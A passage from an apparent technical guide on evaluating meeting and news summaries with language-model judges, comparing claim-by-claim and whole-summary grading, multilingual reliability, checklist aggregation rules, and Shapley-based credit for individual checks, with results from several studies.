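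Dropped hedges are easier to handle. If the source reports that people believed the Earth was flat and the summary claims that it was flat, *FaithBench* counts this as unwanted. Ding and colleagues' prompt allows a summary to be less certain than the source, but not more certain. If Priya had said that the scanners "should" arrive on 14 May, a summary saying they "may" arrive would pass, and one saying they "will" arrive would fail.

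Their annotation guidelines also let a summary state a claim as fact when the source clearly attributes it to someone. This is too lenient for meeting summaries, where it often matters who said something.

Merged events are hard to catch because every detail can be in the source. One source in *FaithBench* gives the weight and length of goldfish and then of koi, and the summary gives the goldfish's weight for koi. In another, an actress finished filming a television revival in 2016 and it came out in 2017, but the summary gives 2017 as the year she reprised the role. The depot summary's wrong opening date is the same kind of mistake. A judge that searches the transcript for "14 May" will find the passage about the scanners and may accept the date, whereas one that searches for the depot's opening will find the right date. The prompt should therefore tell the judge to look up the event first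 and then compare the details.

### Claim by claim or the whole summary

A judge can grade a summary as a whole or one claim at a time. Grading claim by claim has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the summary as a list of short claims, such as "The depot will open on 14 May" and "A strike delayed the scanners".
2. The judge compares each claim with the source.
3. A program fails the summary if the judge rejects any claim.

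To grade a whole summary, the judge reads it with the source and returns one verdict, often after commenting on each sentence. Tamber and colleagues tried both this method and claim-by-claim grading on their four datasets, using Llama-3.3 70B to split the summaries into claims. The table compares each judge's average balanced accuracy when grading claim by claim with the better of its two whole-summary scores from the earlier comparison of judge models.

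| Judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Splitting the summary into claims helped the weakest judge by 9 points, but the four larger judges did better with the whole summary. The whole-summary results use the better of two prompts, which slightly favours that method. However, even with the worse prompt, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3 70B did better with the whole summary than claim by claim.

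One of the whole-summary prompts, from *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, had the judge label each sentence. A judge grading the whole summary can therefore examine each sentence closely, while still seeing the ones around it, instead of relying on an overall impression.

Splitting a summary into claims can change its meaning. Suppose the transcript and the summary both read "The depot will open on 20 May if the scanners arrive on time." A model might split this into "The depot will open on 20 May" and "The scanners will arrive on time". The transcript supports neither claim, so a faithful summary fails. Splitting can also let an unfaithful summary pass. Suppose "The scanners are late, so spending has to stay under £40,000" contains two true claims and an invented link between them. If the model splits the sentence at "so", the link is lost and the grader can't check it.

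*The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, describes a conflict between isolating each fact and restoring the context that gives it meaning. It proposes finding evidence for the separate parts of a claim but scoring that evidence against the full claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It describes the evidence on splitting as mixed, with both gains in accuracy and added noise.

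The way the judge gets its evidence may explain part of this. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had people mark the evidence for each one. Splitting improved the verdicts on the rumours when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, but it did not help, and often made the verdicts worse, when all the evidence for the rumour was repeated after each claim. The second setup resembles giving a judge the whole transcript with every claim.

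Short excerpts may therefore work better. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. But a claim missing from the excerpt may still appear elsewhere in the transcript, so checking for inventions still requires searching the whole source.

The best argument for close inspection is that people also miss errors when they judge a summary as a whole. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five models grade summaries from four datasets sentence by sentence. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the dataset. An annotator reviewed a sample of 78 sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

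Some of the apparent mistakes of claim-by-claim judges may therefore be errors in the human labels. Label errors can't explain the whole difference in Tamber and colleagues' results, though. Splitting summaries into claims hurt GPT-4o most on RAGTruth, where its score fell from 85.1% to 75.7%, and annotators of that dataset had marked the exact words that were wrong. The evidence favours giving a strong judge the whole summary and having it check each sentence in turn.

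### Showing the judge errors that people have marked

Tamber and colleagues also developed FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge other summaries of the same source, with errors marked by people, before it grades a new one. Each marked error has a *FaithBench* label and a reference to the relevant part of the source. They tested the method on 75 *FaithBench* articles with ten summaries each. The judge saw nine summaries with their annotations and graded the tenth.

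With examples, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. Without them, the best result on *FaithBench* was 68.8%, also by o3-mini. The table compares FaithJudge's verdicts with the human labels.

| Human label | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 | 203 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 | 84 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 | 67 |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 | 396 |

The judge caught 322 of 396 unwanted cases (81.3%) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (86.7%). The mean of these two rates is 84.0%, which excludes the 151 benign and questionable summaries. The judge handled those less predictably, and flagged 34 of the 84 benign ones (40%).

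A company that uses such a judge has to decide whether benign cases count as good or bad. If they count as good, the share of good summaries passed falls from 86.7% to 78.7% (226 of 287). If they count as bad, the share of bad summaries caught falls from 81.3% to 74.2% (356 of 480). Balanced accuracy is about 80% either way. Tamber and colleagues tried giving the judge a separate label for benign cases, but it used the label for only 10 of the 84 and labeled 51 of them consistent.

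The method helps most when errors are hard to spot. On RAGTruth summaries, it raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9%, a much smaller gain. With more examples, the judge caught more bad summaries but passed slightly fewer good ones.

This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that a reference summary makes a judge worse. The difference may be that a clean reference shows only one acceptable way to summarise the source, while the marked errors show where models go wrong. If several models misread the same passage, the marked errors direct the judge to it.

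FaithJudge's main limit is that people have to annotate summaries of every source. With nine per transcript, the company would need 9,000 annotated summaries to grade its 1,000 meetings, which defeats the purpose of using a judge. The method is better suited to comparing models on a fixed set of sources. The company could annotate nine summaries each for 50 transcripts, 450 in all, and reuse them whenever it considers a new model.

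### Using debate to find ambiguous summaries

One of the ambiguous summaries that Koupaee and colleagues collected describes the source's "converted trawler" as a fishing boat. Whether this is faithful depends on whether a converted trawler is still a fishing boat.

Koupaee and colleagues look for such cases by having several copies of a model debate:

1. Two copies start from the position that the summary is faithful, and two from the position that it is not, whatever they would have concluded themselves.
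2. In each round, every copy reads the others' arguments and gives its own verdict with reasons. The debate ends when all four agree, or after three rounds.
3. If they still disagree, further copies read the arguments and decide by majority vote.

The assigned positions help because a model can often find an error when it has to argue that there is one. On summaries of meetings, Llama 3 70B reached a balanced accuracy of 68.2% on its own, 69.1% in a debate without assigned positions and 75.1% with them. Running three debates at once raised balanced accuracy to 78.1%. Debate also caused more false alarms.

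To test whether debate reveals ambiguity, Koupaee and colleagues had linguists check 770 sentences from the meeting summaries, and the linguists found 131 of them ambiguous. A model was then given the arguments from the debate and a list of types of ambiguity, and it called a sentence ambiguous if both sides had made a sound case. Its balanced accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 59.3% when it had the list but no debate. Asking the model for a verdict 41 times and treating a near-even split as a sign of ambiguity gave 52.0%, hardly better than chance, apparently because a model can settle on the same reading each time.

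An accuracy of 71.4% is too low for removing summaries automatically. If the model were equally good at recognising ambiguous and clear sentences, it would find about 94 of the 131 ambiguous ones but also flag about 183 of the 639 clear ones. Debate also takes a lot of computation, with up to 12 arguments per summary before the final vote. The company could use debate only for summaries on which two judges disagree, and have a person read the ones it flags. If a summary does have two readings, that person can remove it from the labelled set so the judge isn't marked wrong for choosing one.

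## Questions about language

The company learns little from a judge that answers "no" to "Is the summary well written?" The summary might be in the wrong language, impossible to understand, ungrammatical or repetitive, and each fault needs a different remedy. The checklist should therefore have a separate check for each one. If the company wants English summaries of the depot meeting, the checks could look like this:

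| Check | A summary that fails only this check |
|---|---|
| Is the summary in English? | "Das Depot öffnet am 20. Mai. Tom informiert die Belegschaft." |
| Can someone who has not seen the transcript understand it? | "It will open then, and he will tell them about the other one." |
| Is every sentence grammatical? | "The depot will opening on 20 May. Tom will tells the staff." |
| Is it free of needless repetition? | "The depot will open on 20 May. Tom will tell the staff. The opening date is 20 May." |

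The German summary passes the grammar check only if the judge applies the rules of German. The prompt should include this instruction, or the summary will fail two checks for one fault. The second summary is grammatical, but a reader can't tell what "it" or "the other one" refers to. The grammar check also needs a rule for fragments such as "Scanners two weeks late", which are normal in minutes.

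### The questions in SEAHORSE

Three of these four checks appear in *SEAHORSE* (2023), a dataset from Google with human ratings of 96,645 summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Eight models wrote most of the summaries, and the rest were human-written references. Trained raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to six questions:

1. Can the rater read and understand the summary?
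2. Is it free of unnecessary repetition?
3. Is it grammatical?
4. Does the article support all of its information?
5. Does it capture the article's main ideas?
6. Does it represent the article concisely?

The raters saw only the summary while answering the first three questions, then were shown the article before the fourth. If they answered "no" to the first question, they skipped the rest. None of the six questions covers whether the summary is in the requested language, so the company has to add that check.

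The sixth question, on conciseness, overlaps with the two before it. When raters found unsupported information or missing main ideas, they also marked the summary as not concise more than 99% of the time, as their instructions implied they should. On a checklist, the sixth question would mostly count the same fault twice.

Some of the summaries had more than one rater. Overall, pairs of raters gave the same answer 82% of the time.

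| Question | Raters agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 93% | 0.49 |
| Free of repetition | 97% | 0.87 |
| Grammatical | 89% | 0.35 |
| Supported by the article | 73% | 0.47 |
| Main ideas | 68% | 0.40 |
| Concise | 72% | 0.41 |

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Grammar has the lowest alpha even though raters agreed on 89% of the summaries, because most of the summaries were grammatical and two raters who often say "yes" will often agree by chance. The alpha and the 89% agreement together imply that chance alone would produce agreement of about 83%, and 89% is only about a third of the way from there to 100%.

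Raters agreed much more about repetition. A model trained on the ratings also predicted repetition best, with a correlation of 0.86 with the human answers, compared with 0.52 for understandability and 0.45 for grammar. The company should expect its own labellers to disagree about grammar, and should give them examples of what counts as an error before they start.

### Why the judge should not see the source at first

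Grading the language without the transcript prevents two mistakes. A person who has read the transcript knows what "It will open then" refers to and may not notice that the sentence is unclear. They may also notice a wrong date and mark the language down for it.

People let one quality affect their rating of another. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that the crowd workers who rated SummEval gave almost interchangeable scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, while the experts distinguished between these qualities.

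A program can run a judge in the same two steps:

1. It sends the judge the summary alone, with the language checks.
2. It starts a new conversation and sends the source and the summary, with the checks on faithfulness and omissions.

The new conversation prevents the first set of answers from influencing the second. The first step takes little compute because it leaves out the transcript, which is usually much longer than the summary. If the judge can't understand the summary, the program can skip the second step, but it should then record the content as unchecked.

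A judge that can't see the source can still mark down a statement for seeming implausible, so the prompt should address this. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt for comparing the fluency of two texts that includes the line "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly." The prompt also includes instructions to accept technical language that is hard for outsiders and to penalise stray symbols and corrupted markup.

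A badly chosen instruction can make the language score unreliable. Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score SummEval summaries from 1 to 5, showing them the article for every criterion except fluency. On the other three criteria, the judges' agreement with experts, measured by alpha, was between 0.48 and 0.64. On fluency it was -0.42 for Gemma and -0.11 for Qwen, which means they disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict. One possible reason is that the scoring instructions asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case.

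The models seem to have had the information they needed to judge fluency. Haldar and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict the experts' fluency ratings, and reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60. Part of the gain over the judges' own answers comes from training on expert ratings, which the judges never saw. Still, a judge's answer can fail to reflect what the model has detected, so the company should also test the wording of its language checks, for example on summaries with scrambled words.

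### What ordinary software can check

A language-identification program can handle the first check. It runs in a fraction of a second, costs almost nothing and gives the same answer every time. It is less reliable for very short texts, closely related languages and languages with little text online. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) used figures from one such program, CLD2, to estimate how much of the web is in each language, and warn that it probably undercounts languages such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

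Software can also count repeated phrases. One summary in *SEAHORSE* reads "Make your face feel emotional. Relax your face. Relax your face." A program that looks for repeated sentences or three-word sequences will catch this. It will miss "The depot will open on 20 May" followed by "The opening date is 20 May" because the wording differs, and it may flag a name or job title that the summary has to repeat. The company can use the program to fail summaries for exact repetition and leave other kinds to the judge.

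Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool apply written rules and show which rule a sentence breaks, so a person can easily check the result. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how non-native English affects language models, uses LanguageTool to find errors in spelling, grammar and style, and a model judge to rate broader qualities such as organisation and vocabulary.

Nadăș, Dioșan and Pișcoran (2026), in *TF3-RO-50M*, combined several of these tools. They trained small models to write fables in Romanian, and assessed them with LanguageTool, measures of repeated wording and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They turned the LanguageTool results into a score:

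score = 1 − errors / words

The faulty depot summary from earlier has 23 words and one grammatical error, "will telling", so it would score 1 − 1/23, or 0.96. A summary ten times as long with the same single error would score 0.996. The score is useful for comparing models over many texts, but for a yes/no check the company should use the number of errors.

The Romanian study also shows that a single automatic measure can mislead. One program measured how evenly each story mentioned its characters, as a sign of coherence. A heavily compressed version of the model scored unusually well because it repeated itself, as in a story where "the sly crow" shared its plan with "the sly crow". The judge found this version's writing much less fluent and reported many more mistakes. In another story, the model described an eagle, a masculine noun in Romanian, with the feminine form of "strong".

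Nadăș and colleagues had Romanian speakers inspect some of the texts but did no large human evaluation, so the study doesn't show which tool was right most often. A company could reasonably start with software for language identification, exact repetition and common grammatical errors, and use the judge for understandability, paraphrased repetition and errors the grammar checker has no rule for.

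### How reliable judges are outside English

A model that writes a language well may still miss errors in it. Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS had linguists write 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them with a grammatical error. They asked more than 50 models whether each sentence had "any grammar or spelling issues". One Finnish example uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan", and three of the five models used to select sentences missed the error.

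The best model had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences, this means at most about 68% of its answers were right. The models erred mainly by accepting ungrammatical sentences. Burkert and colleagues chose sentences that had already fooled at least two models, so the error rates on ordinary summaries should be much lower. For grading summaries, the direction of the errors matters more than their rate, because a judge that accepts bad grammar makes the evaluated model look better than it is.

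Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. They used five judges, five tasks and 25 languages, and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater. Kappa is 1 if a judge's verdicts match in every language and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. The average was about 0.3.

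One of the tasks was to judge summaries of how-to guides, with 142 summaries in each of 18 languages. These are the results for yes/no verdicts:

| Judge | Reference summaries passed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse 32B | 89.9% | 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 67.7% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 59.8% | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.1% | 0.17 |

Fu and Liu gave the judges only human-written reference summaries and treated these summaries as correct. The middle column therefore shows whether the judges accept good summaries, but the experiment doesn't test whether they catch bad ones.

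Some of the rejected summaries may also have been faulty. The how-to guides come from WikiLingua, one of the four sources used in *SEAHORSE*. Raters in that study found that only 54% of the reference summaries were fully supported by their articles. Such faults would affect the pass rates more than the kappas, because a fault in the content should lead to the same verdict in every language.

Graders were least consistent in languages with little training data. Neither larger models nor special multilingual training reliably improved consistency, but three other choices usually helped. Yes/no questions gave more consistent verdicts than grades from 1 to 5, and asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa in each comparison. On the summaries, a majority vote of the three open models reached a kappa of 0.42, higher than any of the three alone.

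These judges are old, but newer ones also disagree outside English. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed about made-up content in Bangla summaries. The study had no English comparison, so it is unclear how much of that disagreement was due to the language.

The amount of text available in a language also doesn't reliably predict how well a model will grade summaries in it. *SteerEval* (Casola, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on the five non-English languages in *SEAHORSE*. Averaged over the six questions, the correlations between the models' scores and the human ratings were mostly below 0.3. German usually had the lowest correlation, although models have plenty of German text to learn from. Grammar was the hardest question on average, and understandability was the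 easiest.

A prompt that works well with one judge can work poorly with another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the same prompting strategy produced both the highest correlation with human ratings of translations (0.455, with Gemma) and the lowest (0.219, with Aya).

The company therefore needs labelled summaries in every language it uses, but researchers often skip this step. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual settings or in languages with few resources:

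| How the papers checked the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with human or other trusted labels in at least one language | 23 |
| Checked only whether it was consistent | 2 |
| Did not check it | 8 |

Three of the eight papers with no check judged texts in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage. Some of the 23 papers in the first row did not test the judge in all of their languages. One built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

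The review recommends having people grade at least a small sample in each language. It also recommends keeping older measures where reference texts exist, because comparing characters or words can reveal that a model has written in the wrong variety of a language.

### When language affects the verdict on content

Good writing can hide an invention, and clumsy writing can look like a factual error. Compare two summaries of the depot meeting:

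- "The depot will open on 14 May, which gives Tom plenty of time to inform the staff."
- "Depot is open at 20 May, Tom he tell staff, money must under £40,000."

When grading faithfulness, a judge that relies on its overall impression may pass a summary that reads well but has the wrong date, and fail one that is badly written but entirely correct.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found evidence of this effect in judges that saw both an answer and the reasoning behind it. Breaking up the reasoning with four true but irrelevant statements made almost all the judges less likely to accept the answer, although the answer had not changed. The paper concludes that fluent reasoning helps wrong answers pass. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since the judges may have been responding to the irrelevant statements rather than the loss of fluency.

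The effect can distort a comparison between two models. Suppose each model writes 1,000 summaries, of which 200 are unfaithful, but one writes clumsily and the other fluently. The judge wrongly fails 15% of the clumsy model's faithful summaries and catches 80% of its unfaithful ones. For the fluent model, the rates are 5% and 60%. The judge then fails 280 of the clumsy model's summaries (120 + 160) and 160 of the fluent model's (40 + 120), although both models are equally faithful.

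Running the checks in two steps prevents the source from influencing the language verdict, but the judge still sees the summary's wording when it checks the content. The prompt for the second step should therefore include an instruction to ignore grammar and style unless they change the meaning. The company can test whether this works by adding grammatical errors to faithful summaries and checking whether the faithfulness verdict changes.

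The company should report the language result separately, however it later combines the checks. In *SEAHORSE*, raters found 97% of the reference summaries understandable, 97% free of repetition and 91% grammatical, but only 54% fully supported by the article. These four figures average 85%, which looks respectable even though almost half of the summaries contain unsupported information. Separate results would also show the company what to fix, since a grammar checker can correct "will telling" but can't verify that the depot opens on 20 May.

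## Turning the answers into a verdict

The checklist has ten yes-or-no questions: five on faithfulness, one on the main points and four on language. A program must turn the ten answers into a pass or a fail, and different rules give different results. For example, two summaries of the depot meeting might each have one fault. One wrongly blames a strike for the late scanners, and the other says "Tom will telling the staff". Each gets nine "yes" answers and one "no".

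| Rule | Invented strike | Grammatical error |
|---|---|---|
| All-must-pass | Fail | Fail |
| At most one "no" | Pass | Pass |
| No "no" on content, at most one on language | Fail | Pass |
| Separate results | Fails on content only | Fails on language only |

The company probably minds the strike more, and only the last two rules treat the summaries differently. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for long research reports written by AI, makes a similar distinction with weights from -5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a criterion as mandatory. A report's score is the sum of the weights it earns divided by the total of the positive weights. *ResearchRubrics* warns that a report scoring 60% could lack something essential or only lack polish.

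A weighted score becomes a verdict once it has a threshold. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for building such tests, a text passes if the weights of the checks it satisfies add up to at least the threshold. Suppose the company gives each of the six content checks a weight of 0.15 and each of the four language checks 0.025, and sets the threshold at 0.9. The summary with the strike scores 0.85 and fails, while the one with the grammatical error scores 0.975 and passes. But a summary that failed all four language checks would score 0.9 and also pass, even if it were unreadable.

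Weights can also reflect how reliable the answers are. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that equal weights give a doubtful answer about tone as much influence as a near-certain one about length. But fine-tuning the weights may not be worth much effort. When *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed only how it weighted and grouped the same criteria and answers, accuracy did not consistently improve. With one judge, the more elaborate weighting raised accuracy by 0.27 percentage points. These results are for weighted scores, where one wrong "no" only lowers the total, so they may not apply to all-must-pass.

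### What all-must-pass costs

Suppose each of the ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good summaries, and the mistakes are independent. A good summary passes only if it survives all ten:

good passed = 0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

About 40 of the company's 100 good summaries would fail, even though no single check fails more than about five of them. Someone reviewing the checks one by one would miss the problem. Each check could wrongly fail only about 1% of good summaries if 90% of them are to pass overall.

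The share of good summaries that pass every check depends on how much the checks' mistakes overlap. Suppose each of ten checks wrongly fails five out of 100 good summaries. If they all fail the same five, 95% still pass, but if each fails a different five, only 50% do. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested whether multiplying the checks' pass rates together predicts this share. Across 12 versions of a checklist, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual share of good outputs that passed.

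Allowing one "no" would raise the share of good summaries passed from 60% to about 91% in the same example. It would also pass any bad summary that fails only one check, such as the one with the invented strike.

### How the checklist sets the pass rate

Asgari and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge's strictness comes from the model or from the checklist. They made up 12 cloud computing systems, each with an inventory that contained two security problems and some minor issues. They then prepared 72 reports on these systems, of which 24 were correct and 48 had one planted flaw: a missed problem, an invented one, a problem in the wrong place or an exaggerated risk. The judge compared each report with the inventory.

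One checklist had six checks per system, written by hand, and another had twelve, written by Claude Opus 5.5. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, applied each checklist in three ways. This table gives the share of correct reports that passed:

| Checklist | Yes/no, all-must-pass | Read as one paragraph | Each check scored 1 to 5, all at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written checks | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
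| Twelve model-written checks | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Every version caught all the flawed reports, but the first eight model-written checks, used alone, passed only 2.1% of the correct reports. Most of the checks that failed correct reports required something the task did not, such as a recommendation to turn off public access. A comparable check for meeting summaries would be "Does the summary suggest how to avoid further delays?"

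Changing the judge made little difference. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports with the hand-written checklist and 0% to 4.2% with the model-written one. When asked only whether a report was correct, without a checklist, all three passed every correct report. But Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a problem, and the other two passed at least 75% of them, because the prompt had no instruction to check for omissions.

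The comparison makes the hand-written checks look better than they are, because their author knew which flaws the reports would contain. When Asgari and colleagues added to each inventory a problem that the author had not planned for, the checks caught none of the 12 reports that left it out.

They repeated the experiment on texts with human labels. They took 146 summaries of chats and meetings from SummEdits, a set of summaries with small factual changes, and 160 responses from RAGTruth, half of them answers to questions and half news summaries. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset, in order of importance, so the first three or six could serve as shorter checklists.

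| What Sonnet applied | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, going from three checks to ten lowered the share of good responses that passed by 36 points and raised the share of bad ones caught by less than three points. The check against conclusions that go beyond the source rejected more than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions. One response it rejected says that Oracle has two chief executives because its founder stepped down. The passages report that he stepped down and named two successors, so the annotators accepted the inference.

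When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the good RAGTruth responses, up from 41.2% when every check had to pass. The wording of the checks was the same, so the likely cause is the change of rule. A judge giving one overall verdict can pass a response despite a borderline inference, but when every check must pass, one failed check is enough to fail the response.

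The plain question did much better here than in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, where it led GPT-4o to pass nearly everything. The data differ, but this suggests that a 2026 judge needs less help from a checklist to detect unfaithful statements. On SummEdits, the free-form verdict had the highest balanced accuracy in the table, at 83.6%. On RAGTruth, three checks scored slightly higher than it did, at 85.0% compared with 84.4%. A longer checklist therefore needs some other benefit to justify it, such as catching omissions or showing what is wrong with a summary.

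Changing the rule can also stop a bad checklist from failing most correct reports. On an extended set of 108 reports, a different model-written checklist passed 5.6% of correct reports under all-must-pass and 69.4% when one "no" was allowed. But if each check looks for a different fault, the looser rule would pass a report with a single fault. In the answers Asgari and colleagues list for one system, the hand-written checks caught five of the six flawed reports under all-must-pass. Four of those five failed only one check, so allowing one "no" would catch only one flawed report. Finding and fixing the checks that fail good summaries is better than loosening the rule.

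Asgari and colleagues invented both the security reports and the systems they describe, and each comparison used only 24 to 36 correct reports. Every judge was a Claude model, and so was every model that wrote a checklist. The finding that the choice of judge hardly matters may therefore not hold for weaker models or other families. In 2025, Tamber and colleagues found large differences between judges.

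### Credit and blame for each check

To find the troublesome checks, the company needs to know which ones catch bad summaries and which ones fail good ones. Counting each check's "no" answers is misleading, because three checks that fail the same bad summary would each get full credit for one catch. Asgari and colleagues divide the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Their example has four checks, A to D, and five outputs:

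| Output | Human label | Checks answered "no" | Share for each of those checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Bad | A | 1 credit |
| R2 | Bad | A, B | 1/2 credit |
| R3 | Bad | B, C, D | 1/3 credit |
| R4 | Good | D | 1 blame |
| R5 | Good | None | None |

To see where the shares come from, start with an empty checklist, which passes everything, and add the four checks in random order. The verdict on R2 changes from pass to fail as soon as A or B arrives. Each of them arrives before the other in half of all orders, so each gets half the credit. C and D never change the verdict on R2 and get nothing. The same argument works for any output that fails:

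share = 1 / (number of checks answered "no")

A share counts as credit if the output is bad and as blame if it is good. A check also has a *unique catch* if it is the only one that fails a bad output. Adding up the shares gives:

| Check | Credit | Blame | Unique catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

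The credits add up to three, the number of bad outputs caught, and the blame adds up to one, the number of good outputs failed. Deleting A would let the bad output R1 pass, so A has to stay. Deleting D would let the good output R4 pass without letting any bad output through, because B and C still fail R3. Deleting either B or C would not change any verdict.

The company should recalculate after every deletion. If it removed both B and C, D would become the only check that fails R3. A check with no credit may still be useful, because the labelled summaries may not contain the fault it tests for. For example, if nobody in the labelled meetings mentioned money, a check on spending limits would get no credit.

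The calculation uses only the judge's stored answers and a human label of good or bad for each summary. The company has both for its 200 labelled summaries, so it doesn't need to run the judge again.

### Why a model should not revise its own checklist

Asking a model to improve the checklist instead can make it reject correct reports. Asgari and colleagues had Opus, Sonnet and Haiku review checklists for ambiguity and gaps over four rounds, without any human labels. The hand-written checklist initially passed 97.2% of the correct reports. After review by Opus, it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. It passed 5.6% after review by Haiku and 63.9% after review by Sonnet.

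The models had added requirements that reflected their own standards for a good report. For example, the number of checks requiring advice on how to fix the problems rose from 1 to between 11 and 13 across the 12 systems. Such advice can be useful, but a report didn't need it to be correct.

Revision could also make a checklist too lenient. One checklist, which Opus had already corrected using human verdicts, included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted this question in nearly every system, calling it "vague" in one of its notes. Sonnet replaced it with a list of expected items, and in several systems Haiku wrote the expected answer into it. Before these revisions, the checklist caught 100% of unforeseen omissions. Afterwards it caught 8% and 25% in the two Opus runs, 25% with Sonnet and 67% with Haiku. For meeting summaries, the equivalent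 question would be "Does the summary include every other decision the team made?", which is vague because nobody can list in advance what a team will decide.

The models' deletions were poor, judged by credit and blame. Across all revisions of the security checklists, they deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had caught something that no other check caught and only 2 had ever helped to fail a correct report.

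Having the model test its own checklist didn't help either. Starting from the model-written checklist that passed 5.6% of correct reports, the model wrote 72 test reports and decided which ones should pass. A judge then graded them with the checklist, and the model revised the checklist wherever the judge's verdicts differed from its own. The judge and the model agreed on 71 or 72 of the 72 reports in every round, yet after three rounds the checklist still failed 94% of the correct reports. The checklist unnecessarily required advice on fixing the problems, and the model had included that advice in the test reports it meant to pass, so the tests didn't reveal the mistake.

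A few dozen human labels helped much more. Asgari and colleagues showed Opus 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail", without reasons, along with the judge's answers, and marked where the two disagreed. After one revision, the checklist passed 81% to 83% of correct reports and still caught every flaw it had caught before. Some of those reports were among the 36 Opus had seen. On the other eight systems, the checklist passed 75% of correct reports.

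The same method worked on the other two datasets, with 46 labelled summaries from SummEdits and 48 labelled responses from RAGTruth. The table shows results on the texts whose labels Opus had not seen:

| Ten-check list by Opus | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 72.5% | 79.6% | 42.9% | 91.1% |
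| Revised with human labels | 78.4% | 81.6% | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| After two more rounds without labels | 58.8% | 85.7% | 48.2% | 94.6% |

The labels had shown that annotators accepted light inference and small errors in unimportant details. The next revision made without labels brought back a strict check on every detail. The best revised checklists reached a balanced accuracy of about 80% on both datasets, slightly below the free-form verdict's on the full sets. Revising with labels recovered most of the accuracy lost by using the RAGTruth checklist, but the checklist still did no better than the plain question.

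*ResearchRubrics* found a similar problem with a different task and judges from three companies. Having a model expand and rephrase expert-written criteria reduced the judges' agreement with people by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. Adding a few short examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to three points.

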